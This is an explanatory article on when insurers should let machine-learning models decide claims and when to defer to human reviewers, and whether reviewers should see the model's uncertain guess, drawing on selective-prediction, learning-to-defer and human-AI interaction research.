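# Withholding uncertain AI outputs and sending the case to a person: insurance claims and other high-stakes work

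## How a claim is decided and where the model's guess enters

Insurers use machine-learning models to help decide claims, and on some claims the model's answer is little better than a guess. A company has to decide in advance how to handle such answers. It can let the answer take effect anyway, show it to a human reviewer with a warning, or withhold it from the reviewer, who then decides from the file alone. Whether withholding is the better choice depends largely on how well the model's own scores identify its mistakes and on what people do with a doubtful answer once they have seen it.

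The model's guess is its proposed decision on a claim, such as "pay" or "refuse". The reviewer is the person who decides a claim that the system has not settled itself. This is an adjuster for house or car claims and a nurse or doctor for health insurance claims. A refusal is any decision against the claimant, including paying less or paying late.

### From the first report to the appeal

Suppose a homeowner finds water under her kitchen floor and asks her insurer to pay $9,000 for repairs. Her policy covers damage from a burst pipe but excludes damage from a leak that has seeped for months.

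The claim starts at intake, when a claim handler registers it and takes notes on the homeowner's account. A model can contribute a triage score at this stage, which is used to send simple claims to a fast track and difficult ones to a specialist. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarised the answers of 194 home insurers for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. Of those insurers, 44 used models for triage.

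Next, the insurer has to extract the date of loss, cause and cost from the plumber's invoice, the photographs and the homeowner's emails, and enter them in a file. Language models can extract these details from free text, and insurers also use them to write claim summaries for adjusters, as Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators in August, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). He warned that such output can sound confident when it is wrong.

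The coverage check then compares the file with the policy to see whether the policy was in force and whether it covers the cause of the damage. A model's output here is a match or a mismatch or, on the kitchen claim, a flag on the seepage exclusion. Assessment puts a price on the damage. In Gaffney's survey, 36 home insurers used models to evaluate images of a loss, and insurers also used fraud models to refer suspicious claims for investigation.

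All of this feeds the decision to pay, pay in part or refuse, which is the only step that involves a guess in the strict sense. Few home insurers used models for this decision in 2023. Gaffney counted two that used them to determine the settlement amount and a couple more that were researching their use for approval and denial. A companion survey found 50 car insurers using models for settlement amounts. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 44% of large health insurers reported using AI to adjudicate claims. That figure does not show how many of the systems proposed refusals.

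The next step is payment. An "agentic" system, meaning one that carries out a chain of steps with software tools, could route the claim and send the money with no person involved. Imsirovic listed this among the uses that need the strictest controls and described agentic AI in insurance as mostly in early pilots. After paying, the insurer may try to recover the money from whoever caused the damage (subrogation). Insurers use models to help spot the claims where this is worth trying.

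If the insurer refuses, the homeowner can appeal. In health insurance, Mello and colleagues describe tools that identify the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal and draft the appeal letters. But appeals are a weak safeguard, because patients contest only a small fraction of denials and a wrong denial that nobody contests is not corrected. In one study of Medicare Advantage (private plans that deliver US public health insurance, mainly to older people), nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so 82% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for all denials.

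In a live process, the model's role can be limited to suggesting leads for a person to review. Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation*, studied If P&C Insurance, a Nordic and Baltic insurer that processes more than 1.4 million claims a year and handles half of them within 24 hours of the report. In one line of business, a language model scans claim descriptions and handlers' notes for certain parts of a claim that need special treatment (the company keeps the details confidential). The company's baseline analysis found that handlers catch 70% of these parts. The fifth version of the model caught 81% in a labelled test set, where about one in five of its findings was a false alarm. The findings go to a human investigator, who decides whether to open an investigation.

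Health insurers, unlike home insurers, also make prior authorization decisions, ruling on a treatment before the patient receives it. A refusal can therefore mean no treatment rather than a dispute over a bill. In the 2024 survey, 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. The steps are much the same as for a claim: a request arrives, software extracts the medical record, and a person or a model compares the record with the coverage rules. Delay does more harm, though, because the patient is waiting for care, and this is a drawback of any arrangement that sends more cases to busy people.

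### A refusal with a score of 0.64

The photographs of the kitchen show dark staining, which suggests an old leak, but the plumber's invoice describes a split pipe, which suggests a new one. The model returns "refuse" with a confidence score of 0.64.

A confidence score is a number that should reflect how likely a guess is to be right. Because this model can only choose "pay" or "refuse", a score of 0.64 for refusing means 0.36 for paying. If its scores are accurate, about 64 out of 100 refusals at 0.64 would be correct. A company that sent all 100 refusal letters would wrong the other 36 or so claimants, and it would not know which ones. Real models' scores may or may not be accurate, and a score with two decimal places looks equally precise either way.

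The threshold is the score below which the company does not act automatically. If it is set at 0.90, the kitchen claim falls well short and goes to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs compared with a reviewer's time. Even a high score does not always permit automatic action. Mello and colleagues note that many health plans are legally required to have a medical professional review every denial.

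When discussing thresholds, coverage means the share of claims that the system handles automatically, not what the policy insures. If 700 of every 1,000 claims score 0.90 or more and the company automates all of them, coverage is 70% and reviewers receive the other 300. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and sends more claims to reviewers.

Coverage can be very high where mistakes matter little. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sorts wildlife-camera photographs into those with an animal and those without. (Selective prediction is the research name for systems that answer some cases and abstain on others.) The researchers set it to pass only 1% of images to a person, about 50 from a memory card holding 5,000. Overlooking a distant gazelle does little harm, but an insurer would need much better reasons to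 let a model settle 99% of claims.

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Suppose the pipe really did burst. The reviewer reads the suggestion "refuse", takes the dark staining as confirmation and never weighs the invoice. Without the suggestion, she might have started with the invoice and paid the claim. Bondi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too heavily on AI predictions, and other research in which people came to distrust a system after seeing it make mistakes. Correcting one of these problems may make the other worse.

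### Acting alone and showing the guess

What happens to the kitchen claim depends on two settings that people often confuse. One controls whether the system may act alone, and the other controls whether the reviewer sees the model's guess. A company that promises to have a person decide every doubtful claim can still either show that person the guess or withhold it.

The NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, defines three uses of AI in a September 2026 draft of its questionnaire for examining insurers. "Automation" involves no human intervention, "augmentation" suggests an answer to a person who makes the decision, and "support" provides information without suggesting a decision. In these terms, withholding an output moves a claim from automation to support, or to no AI at all, but not to augmentation. *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (Legal 500,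 2026) describes a revised November version of the questionnaire with more guidance on human review.

The draft's form for high-risk models has a single line for the model's type, which doesn't suit a model that withholds some of its outputs. With a threshold of 0.90, the same model would automate the claims it scores highly and make no suggestion on the rest. If an insurer wrote "automate" on the form, the entry would be accurate for most of its claims but would omit the ones an examiner would most want to ask about.

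There is also the matter of what to tell the reviewer about the model's silence. Bondi and colleagues treated this as a separate choice in their experiment, in which people judged wildlife images that the system had declined to settle. Beside each image, participants saw either no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or the prediction together with the news that it had deferred. A message telling the reviewer that the model has declined to give its guess is a deferral notice. For the kitchen claim the main arrangements come out like this:

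| Arrangement | May the system act alone? | Does a reviewer see the guess? | What happens to the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Yes | No reviewer takes part | The refusal goes out to the homeowner |
| Warned output | No | Yes | The reviewer sees "refuse", the score of 0.64 and a sign that the guess may be wrong |
| Withholding with a deferral notice | No | No | The reviewer sees the file and a message that the model has declined to give its guess |
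| Withholding without a deferral notice | No | No | The reviewer sees the file and nothing about the model |

The table leaves out ordinary augmentation, which shows a bare "refuse" with no sign of doubt, whether the guess is at 0.64 or 0.99.

In practice, the rows are less distinct than they look. If a company automates every claim above the threshold and withholds the model's output on the rest without a notice, reviewers will soon work out that the model was unsure about every claim they receive, which is the same information a notice would have given them. Participants in the wildlife experiment had no such clue, because the researchers did not tell them that the system had deferred on every image. An insurer could restore the ambiguity by also sending reviewers some claims that the model scored highly, but this would mean more review work.

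The claim file can also reveal the model's guess. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, medical reviewers may form a preconceived idea of the right answer. On the kitchen claim, a machine-written summary that opens with "long-term seepage" reveals the guess even if the word "refuse" never appears. An insurer that wants to withhold the guess therefore has to decide how much of its models' output from extraction and the coverage check the reviewer should see.

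### Where the idea comes from

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimal rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an item instead of classifying it, and showed how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off against each other. The rule rejects an item when the probability of its most likely class falls below a set level. The later paper *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, which aims to minimize expected loss. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes exact probabilities, but an insurer has only the model's scores.

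Bondi and colleagues observe that earlier work on selective prediction did not model how deferring a case to a person, or the way the system announces the deferral, affects that person's accuracy. Much of that work represented the person's decisions with labels produced earlier by people who did not know they were part of any such system.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tested on 20 popular products. The tenth, "Scope services when in doubt", calls for a system to ask for clarification, or to do less, when it is uncertain about a user's goals. The paper draws on work by Eric Horvitz, a co-author, who two decades earlier had proposed weighing expected benefits and drawbacks to decide when software should act on an inference and when it should wait for the user.

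One example is an autocomplete feature that offers three or four suggestions instead of filling in the text itself. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* illustrates the guideline with AutoReplace in Word. Both examples differ from an insurance claim because the doubt is about what the user wants, and the user can correct a mistake in a second. On the kitchen claim, the doubt is about a pipe and a policy clause, and the homeowner, who bears the consequences of a mistake, never sees the screen. The autocomplete example also doesn't support withholding, because the software stops acting alone but shows more guesses than before, which is closer to showing an output with a warning.

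Amershi and colleagues originally had a separate guideline for handing the case to a person, "fallback to a human where appropriate". They found few applications of it when they inspected 13 products and features, judged it to be an instance of the tenth guideline, and merged it into that one. Microsoft describes the hand-off in a design pattern for systems too uncertain to act. The designer finds the confidence level beyond which failure becomes more likely or more harmful. When the system reaches that level, it falls back to another automated method or to a person, who gets enough notice to react. The pitfalls Microsoft lists include signaling too late and leaving the person unsure what to do next.

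Insurance regulators have heard a similar demand. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* quotes Eric Ellsworth of the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook, who wants a clear workflow for returning control to a person when a model cannot do a task well. Neither Ellsworth nor Microsoft specifies whether that person should see the guess that the system was too unsure to act on.

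## The case for withholding the guess

For a claim like the one about the kitchen floor, comparing costs is enough to rule out automatic action. Hiding the guess from the reviewer as well needs a further argument about what people do with doubtful advice, and there is much less evidence for that argument.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reasons for building systems that can abstain. The system makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps, users may trust it more because they see fewer bad answers, and people handle only a small share of the work. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for also hiding the answer, which is that a doctor cannot rely on a harmful prediction they never see.

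### When acting alone costs more than review

Let p be the chance that the guess is right and L the cost of a wrong decision. If the company acts on the guess, it loses L whenever the guess is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it sends the claim to a reviewer, it pays c for the review and still loses L on the share of such claims, e, that the reviewer gets wrong. Review therefore costs c + eL on average, and acting is cheaper only if

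(1 − p)L < c + eL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

p > 1 − e − c/L

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves the same result for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper is purely theoretical, so it supports the algebra but not any particular threshold.

As an illustration, suppose an insurer puts the average cost of a wrong refusal at $5,000 and of a wrong payment at $1,000. Suppose also that a review costs $60 and reviewers get 8% of the doubtful claims wrong. For refusals, c/L is 0.012 and the threshold is 1 − 0.08 − 0.012 = 0.908. For payments, c/L is 0.06 and the threshold is 0.86.

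On the kitchen claim, neither action comes near its threshold:

| Automatic action | Threshold | Chance that it is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the claim | 0.908 | 0.64 | $1,800 | $460 |
| Pay the claim | 0.86 | 0.36 | $640 | $140 |

The two review costs differ because the formula assigns the reviewer's mistakes the same costs as the model's. In practice the reviewer could err either way on this claim, so the true cost of review is between $140 and $460. Even $460 is less than the $640 cost of the cheaper automatic action. The table also implies that if no reviewer were available, the insurer should pay the homeowner, even though the model rates a refusal as more likely to be correct.

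The exact size of a large loss has little effect on the result. If the insurer used the full $9,000 of the kitchen claim as the cost of a wrong refusal, the threshold would rise only to 0.913. It cannot exceed 0.92, the reviewer's accuracy, because above that point review would make the decision worse even if it were free.

The reviewer's error rate matters much more. Review of the kitchen refusal stops being worthwhile once reviewers get more than about 35% of such claims wrong. The relevant error rate is the one for difficult claims, not the whole caseload. In Jabbour and colleagues' hospital experiment, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision only 62% of the time in cases where the model was mostly wrong. With an error rate of 38%, the refusal threshold would be 0.608, and the 0.64 refusal would go out without review. No comparable figure exists for claims adjusters.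 An insurer that takes its error rate from routine audits, where most claims are easy, will probably set the threshold too high.

### Chow's rule

The threshold is a version of Chow's rule. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system to minimize expected risk, using weights assigned in advance to the consequences of its decisions. As an alternative, he considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still takes Chow's rule as its starting theorem.

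*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d. The system should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − d, answer "no" if it is below d, and reject anything in between. If d is 0.2, answering "yes" requires knowing only that the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

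When the system withholds its guess, somebody still has to decide the insurance claim. The cost of withholding is d = e + c/L, where e is the reviewer's expected mistakes, c is the price of the review and L is the loss. This cost is 0.092 for refusals and 0.14 for payments, and subtracting each from 1 gives the thresholds above. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same form for the cost of consulting an expert, with one part for the expert's errors and a fixed part for the consultation.

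The insurer needs separate thresholds for refusals and payments because a wrong refusal and a wrong payment have different costs. The single threshold of 0.90 used earlier for the kitchen claim is slightly too low for refusals and too high for payments. It would send every payment scored between 0.86 and 0.90 to a reviewer at a net loss. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds take more data and computation to set, but this is a minor obstacle when there are only two.

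They also point out that rejecting a case makes sense only if it costs less than half as much as an error, because guessing at random would cost that much on average. If a review costs $60 and reviewers err 8% of the time, an insurer reaches that limit when the cost of an error (L) falls to about $143. Below that, it would automate every claim, however uncertain the model's output.

The insurer chooses what to include in L. Most health insurance denials go uncontested, and a wrong one then costs the insurer nothing directly and may even save it money. An insurer that counted only its own losses could therefore estimate L accurately and still conclude that it should refuse claims automatically when a refusal is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The case for withholding requires L to include the claimant's loss, and whether to include it is an ethical or regulatory decision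 rather than a mathematical one. Lonkar asks organisations to estimate these quantities or set them through a documented policy process, which would at least let an examiner see what an insurer had left out.

### Why hide the guess as well

Nothing so far requires the company to hide the guess. After deriving the threshold, Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the model's predicted value, its confidence, and the part of the document they came from. This is sensible when the question is whether an invoice shows 1,250 or 12,500, because the reviewer can settle it by looking at the image. There is no such quick check for the kitchen claim, so seeing the word "refuse" could sway the reviewer more.

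The choice between hiding and showing has its own inequality. Each arrangement costs the price of the review plus L times the reviewer's error rate. Hiding the guess is therefore cheaper if

L × (error rate with the guess shown − error rate with it hidden) > extra cost of reviewing without it

Suppose hiding the guess adds $20 of reviewer time per case. If the likely mistake is a wrong refusal that costs $5,000, hiding the guess is worthwhile when it lowers the error rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the likely mistake is a wrong payment that costs $1,000, the reduction has to exceed 2 points. If reviewers do better when they see the guess, the company should show it unless hiding it saves time.

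Whether reviewers see the guess also affects the threshold for automatic action, because e is their error rate under whichever arrangement the company has chosen. If reviewers get 12% of doubtful claims wrong with the guess shown and 8% with it hidden, hiding it raises the threshold from 0.868 to 0.908. More claims then go to reviewers, which is justified because they make fewer errors.

A guess can make reviewers' decisions worse because it influences them most where it is least reliable. Claims fall below the threshold when the evidence available to the model is thin or contradictory. The same evidence is likely to leave a person unsure too, and people who are unsure are easier to lead. On the kitchen claim, for example, the adjuster faces the same conflict between the staining and the invoice as the model does.

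In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, when participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. Seeing the prediction raised participants' agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their own judgment and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

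Bondi and colleagues explain why wrong predictions can influence people more than right ones. Even without seeing the prediction, people agreed with the model 69.6% of the time when it was right and 44.9% when it was wrong, so there were fewer answers for a right prediction to change.

The argument for withholding a guess holds only if a wrong guess hurts sufficiently more than a right guess helps. If the model's scores are accurate, showing guesses scored at 0.64 does net harm only if a wrong guess adds at least 1.8 times as much error as a right guess removes (0.64 divided by 0.36). In the wildlife experiment the ratio was about 1.7, since wrong guesses lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and right guesses raised it by 5.1. At that ratio, showing a guess scored at 0.64 would almost exactly break even. Participants did worse overall with the prediction partly because the researchers had balanced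 the images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

Insurers should not apply these numbers directly, because Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets or for people with more expertise. But the calculation does show a gap in the case for withholding. The threshold of 0.908 for sending a case to a person need not also determine whether that person sees the guess. If the ratio of harm to benefit stayed at 1.7 for all scores, an insurer should hide guesses below about 0.63 and show its reviewers those between 0.63 and 0.908. The argument for hiding a guess is strong when the guess is close to a coin toss and weakens steadily as the score rises.

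### Learning to defer

A plain threshold also treats reviewers as equally reliable on every claim. Suppose the model returns "refuse" with 0.80 confidence on two claims. One is for a leak under a sink, a type of claim reviewers get wrong 8% of the time. The other is for cracks from ground movement, a type they get wrong 30% of the time. The right threshold is 0.908 for the leak and 0.688 for the cracks. On costs alone, the company should send the leak claim to a reviewer and accept the model's refusal of the cracks claim, whereas a single threshold of 0.908 would send both to a reviewer.

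Learning to defer is a method of training the referral rule on this difference between the person and the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it for a system that can either predict or pass the case to a human decision-maker. For each past case, the training procedure uses the loss from the model's prediction and the loss from the human's decision. Let s be 0 if the model decides and 1 if it passes. The procedure then minimizes the sum over all cases of

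(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the human's loss

An ordinary reject option has the same form, with a fixed penalty in place of the human's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case. So a plain threshold is a reasonable choice if reviewers are about equally good on all kinds of cases, but a poor one if their performance varies.

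One example is a model for detecting skin cancer that performs badly on melanomas without pigment. A simple uncertainty threshold would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should refer cases more often than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

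Real decision data were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human with a second model that had some extra information. In one test they made this simulated human less reliable for one group by flipping each decision with a probability of 30%. The group was younger defendants in a criminal-justice dataset and men in a health dataset. The trained rule referred more of the cases on which the simulated human was reliable. In the criminal-justice data it was more accurate than an ordinary reject option at every rate of referral, and the best combinations beat both the model and the simulated human working alone. A threshold on the score couldn't have achieved this, because the score contains no information about whether the model or the human is better at a given kind of case.

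Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert is free. The system should defer when the probability of its most likely answer is no higher than the probability that the expert is right on that case. This is the insurer's threshold with c set to zero and e allowed to vary between claims. They note that their analysis can easily include a cost for consulting the expert.

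One training method adds "defer" to the model's possible outputs. Each training example pushes the model toward the correct answer and, if the expert was right on that example, toward "defer" as well. The model can then concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. A simpler method trains the model first, estimates the expert's reliability separately, and gives each case to the model or the expert, whichever seems more likely to be right. On an image-labelling task with 2,000 training examples and a simulated expert, the first method reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler one 62.3%.

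Higher accuracy can require far more review, though. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated the expert using labels that people had given to images. The joint method got 96.3% of images right, compared with 95.1% for the simpler method, but it sent 48% of them to the expert instead of 21%. If these rates applied to 1,000 insurance claims, the company would pay for about 278 more reviews to prevent 12 mistakes. At $60 a review, each mistake prevented would cost about $1,390, which is worth paying to prevent a wrong refusal but not a wrong payment. An insurer would want to include the price of review in the training, which that test did not do.

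A referral rule can also make decisions more unfair than either the model or the expert would alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets, and compared how often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the model, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when the simpler referral method combined them. An insurer that checks its model and its reviewers separately for discrimination could miss this kind of problem, so it would have to check the final decisions as well.

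Either method is difficult to use for claims because its training needs past claims for which the company knows both the reviewer's decision and the correct one. The correct decision is often unknown for refusals that nobody appealed. And if reviewers could see a model's guesses when they decided the past claims, the records do not show how well they decide without seeing them.

Neither paper compares hiding the guess with showing it. In both, the human decides using the case and any extra information they have, but not the model's guess. The method assumes that the guess is withheld, so its successes are not evidence that withholding is better. More recent work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers experts who receive advice, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers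 several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary, as an insurer's staff do.

### What the case assumes

This threshold depends on accurate confidence scores. If refusals scored at 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, the insurer would automate them at an expected cost of $750 each, when a review would have cost $460. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimates, as they always are in practice. They prefer to set the threshold using the model's measured true and false positive rates and the cost of each outcome. The scores then often need only to rank the cases correctly, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls.

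Even then, some claims that should go to a person may not. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where similar cases have different correct answers, from rejection for novelty, where the training data contained few or no similar cases. The kitchen claim is ambiguous. A claim for a fire in a new type of home battery could be novel, and the model might give it a high score because its training included nothing that would lower the score. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a model that has learned only to tell one class from another cannot detect novelty. An insurer would need a separate check for unfamiliar claims.

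The case also assumes that reviewers decide a withheld claim as they would if the company had no model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that most evaluations of selective prediction make this assumption, because they simulate the human with decisions people made without AI. In their experiment, clinicians who knew the system had abstained left more patients without a treatment they needed.

Adjusters might similarly take a deferral notice as a sign that something is wrong with the claim, and refuse more often. This could raise costs even if they made no more mistakes than before. If reviewers' errors are split evenly between wrong refusals and wrong payments, the average mistake costs $3,000, and an 8% error rate costs $240 per claim. If all of the errors are wrong refusals, the average mistake costs $5,000, and the same error rate costs $400 per claim.

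Finally, reviewers need enough time. If a high threshold forces them to hurry, they will probably make more errors. At an error rate of 20%, the refusal threshold falls from 0.908 to 0.788, so an insurer that understaffs its review team can use the team's poor results to justify more automation. The $60 leaves out the harm of delay to a claimant waiting for a repair or a treatment.

Before testing the system, Lonkar would set limits on both errors and the share of cases sent to review. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the system does not qualify to act alone, and the company is not allowed to relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. An insurer with too few reviewers would have to hire more before it could automate anything.

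## The case for showing the guess with a warning

A guess scored at 0.64 is right more often than a coin toss, so hiding it from the reviewer wastes useful information. For the kitchen claim, the insurer could instead show the adjuster the word "refuse" with a warning that it may be wrong, and trust her to give it the right weight.

Showing the output may also save reading time. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Needs an 'I Don't Know' Feature* gives an example from underwriting, the work of deciding whom to insure and at what price. An underwriter receives a 50-page submission late on a Friday. By Monday morning, software has extracted the details and highlighted the three fields where its output was uncertain. She checks those against the source documents in 20 minutes, corrects one, and quotes a price before lunch. Sam Gobrail, who wrote the article, works for the AI company Upstage and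 builds such systems for insurers. He gives no measurements of the time saved or of errors in the unchecked fields.

No document in the kitchen file settles whether to refuse the claim, but the guess can still direct the adjuster to evidence. If the screen links "refuse" to the photograph of the staining and to the seepage exclusion, an adjuster who would have missed the exclusion reads it. Without the link, she might pay a claim that the policy does not cover, a $1,000 mistake using the earlier figures.

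Gobrail also argues that a system that flags its own uncertainty produces the audit trail he expects regulators to require. A homeowner could use that record on appeal, for example if the model proposed a refusal at 0.64 and the adjuster agreed within a minute. But an insurer can keep such a record without showing the adjuster the guess or its score, and can then check whether an adjuster who hadn't seen the guess reached the same answer.

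### Can more information hurt?

An ideal decision-maker never loses by receiving extra information, because she can ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from this principle. They define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it. The value of the guess to a reviewer is then

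value of her evidence and the guess together − value of her evidence alone

This difference cannot be negative. But people use guesses imperfectly, and Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss a behavioural penalty. Showing the guess makes decisions worse exactly when the penalty is larger than the value.

Suppose a reviewer decides 400 doubtful claims, half of which the insurer should pay. She is right on 75% of them, the AI's guess is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 170 claims, of which she is right on 105 and the guess on 65. If she is equally sure of every decision, she can't tell which disagreements to give way on, and if she gave way on all of them she would make 40 fewer correct decisions. She therefore does best to ignore the guess, so it adds nothing to her accuracy.

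(It could still help the insurer. She is right on 85% of the claims where the two agree and only 62% of those where they differ, so a disagreement is a good reason to get a second opinion. She does not have to see the guess for the insurer to use it this way.)

Now suppose she is 90% accurate on one half of the claims and 60% on the other, and knows which half is which. In the half where she is weaker, the guess is right on 130 claims and she is right on 120, so she should follow the guess there. This raises her total correct from 300 to 310, or 77.5%. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

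| What the reviewer does | Accuracy of the guess | Right out of 400 | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the guess | Any | 300 | 75% |
| Follows it on her weak half | 65% on both halves | 310 | 77.5% |
| Follows it on her weak half | 70% on her strong half, 60% on her weak half | 300 | 75% |
| Follows it on her weak half | 75% on her strong half, 55% on her weak half | 290 | 72.5% |
| Follows it on her strong half by mistake | 65% on both halves | 250 | 62.5% |
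| Follows it on her weak half, but only when the score is high | 80% at high scores, 50% at low scores | 320 | 80% |

In the third and fourth rows, the guess is still right on 65% of all claims, but more of its errors fall on the claims that she also finds hard. A modest increase in this overlap removes the gain, and a larger one causes a loss. This could easily happen when a claim's file is thin or contradictory.

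If the reviewer follows the guess on her strong half, she loses 50 correct decisions, five times as many as she gains by following it on her weak half. To break even, at least five of every six claims on which she follows the guess must come from her weak half. A reviewer who mistakes strong claims for weak ones more than one time in six when she follows the guess would do better without it.

The last row illustrates the argument for adding a warning. In each group of claims, half of the guesses are scored 0.80 and the other half 0.50. The reviewer can follow the guesses scored 0.80 on the half of the claims where she is weaker, and ignore those scored 0.50. Even a reviewer who is 75% accurate on every claim, and who gained nothing from guesses without scores, would reach 77.5% by following the guesses scored 0.80. These gains depend on the scores being accurate.

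Amin and colleagues focus on a common mistake they call correlation neglect, in which a person treats the model's guess as independent of what she already knows, even though both draw on the same evidence. Suppose an adjuster has looked at the stained floor and the invoice and thinks there is a 64% chance that refusing the claim is right. The model returns "refuse" at 0.64 from the same photographs and invoice, so she has learned nothing new. If she treats it as a second opinion, she multiplies the odds (1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16) and becomes 76% sure. If she usually phones the plumber when she is less than 70% sure, she now skips a call that might have settled the claim.

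In their theoretical model, the effect of showing the guess depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, showing the guess helps even a person who makes this mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI's guess does harm, and withholding it is best until the AI improves. With heavy overlap, the best arrangement is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone. An adjuster and an AI that read the same file probably overlap a lot, unless the AI draws on patterns from thousands of past claims or the adjuster can talk to the homeowner. Nobody has used this result to measure the overlap for insurance claims.

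*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much a signal could add to decisions that people already make. An insurer could try applying this measure to the AI's guess. It would need past claims with a known answer that reviewers decided without seeing the guess, the same records needed for learning to defer. If the measure were close to zero, there would be little to gain from showing the guess, however good the warning.

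### What the warning can look like

The most direct warning is a confidence score shown as a percentage. Gobrail's examples are 99% for a date of birth and 62% for a loss history. A system can also express the score as a frequency, such as "right about 6 times in 10 on claims like this one". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI and reduced confirmation bias.

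For an amount of money, the equivalent is a range, such as $6,000 to $11,000 for the kitchen floor. Rollwagen and colleagues gave nurses and shift planners a prototype that forecast staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The participants often misread the intervals and became less confident in their decisions. They were professionals doing a version of their own job, so an insurer should not assume that adjusters will read a range correctly.

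Words are easier to read than intervals, but it is harder to control how people react to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that followed various phrases: 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same to most people, yet the rates differ by 16 points. No phrase corresponds neatly to 0.64. If adjusters reacted to "I'm not sure" as these people did, they would almost always disregard a guess that is right 64 times in 100.

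Flags on single extracted fields, like the yellow highlights in Gobrail's example, are more specific. On the kitchen claim, the software might highlight "duration of leak: several months" and leave the date, address and repair cost unmarked. This shows the adjuster what to check without proposing a decision, although "several months" strongly hints at one.

Another option is to show a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets with a known success rate. The developer runs the model on past cases with known answers and finds the cut-off score that would have kept the right answer in the set, say, 90% of the time. For a new case, the set contains every answer that passes the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer.

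For the cause of the kitchen damage, the prediction set might be "burst pipe" and "long-term seepage", which rules out a roof leak and a flood. This is useful and doesn't push the adjuster towards either remaining cause. But the final decision has only two possible answers, "pay" and "refuse", so when the model is unsure, the set contains both and gives the adjuster no more information than a deferral notice. For a decision with two outcomes, a prediction set on a doubtful claim is therefore a form of withholding.

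*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set of possible answers doesn't show which of them is more credible, so it is hard to predict how people will use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two extremes, an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is in the set and a person who picks from the set at random. If 90% of sets contain the right answer and each has two members, the expert is right 90% of the time and the random picker 45%. The benefit of a set therefore depends largely on the skill of the person using it.

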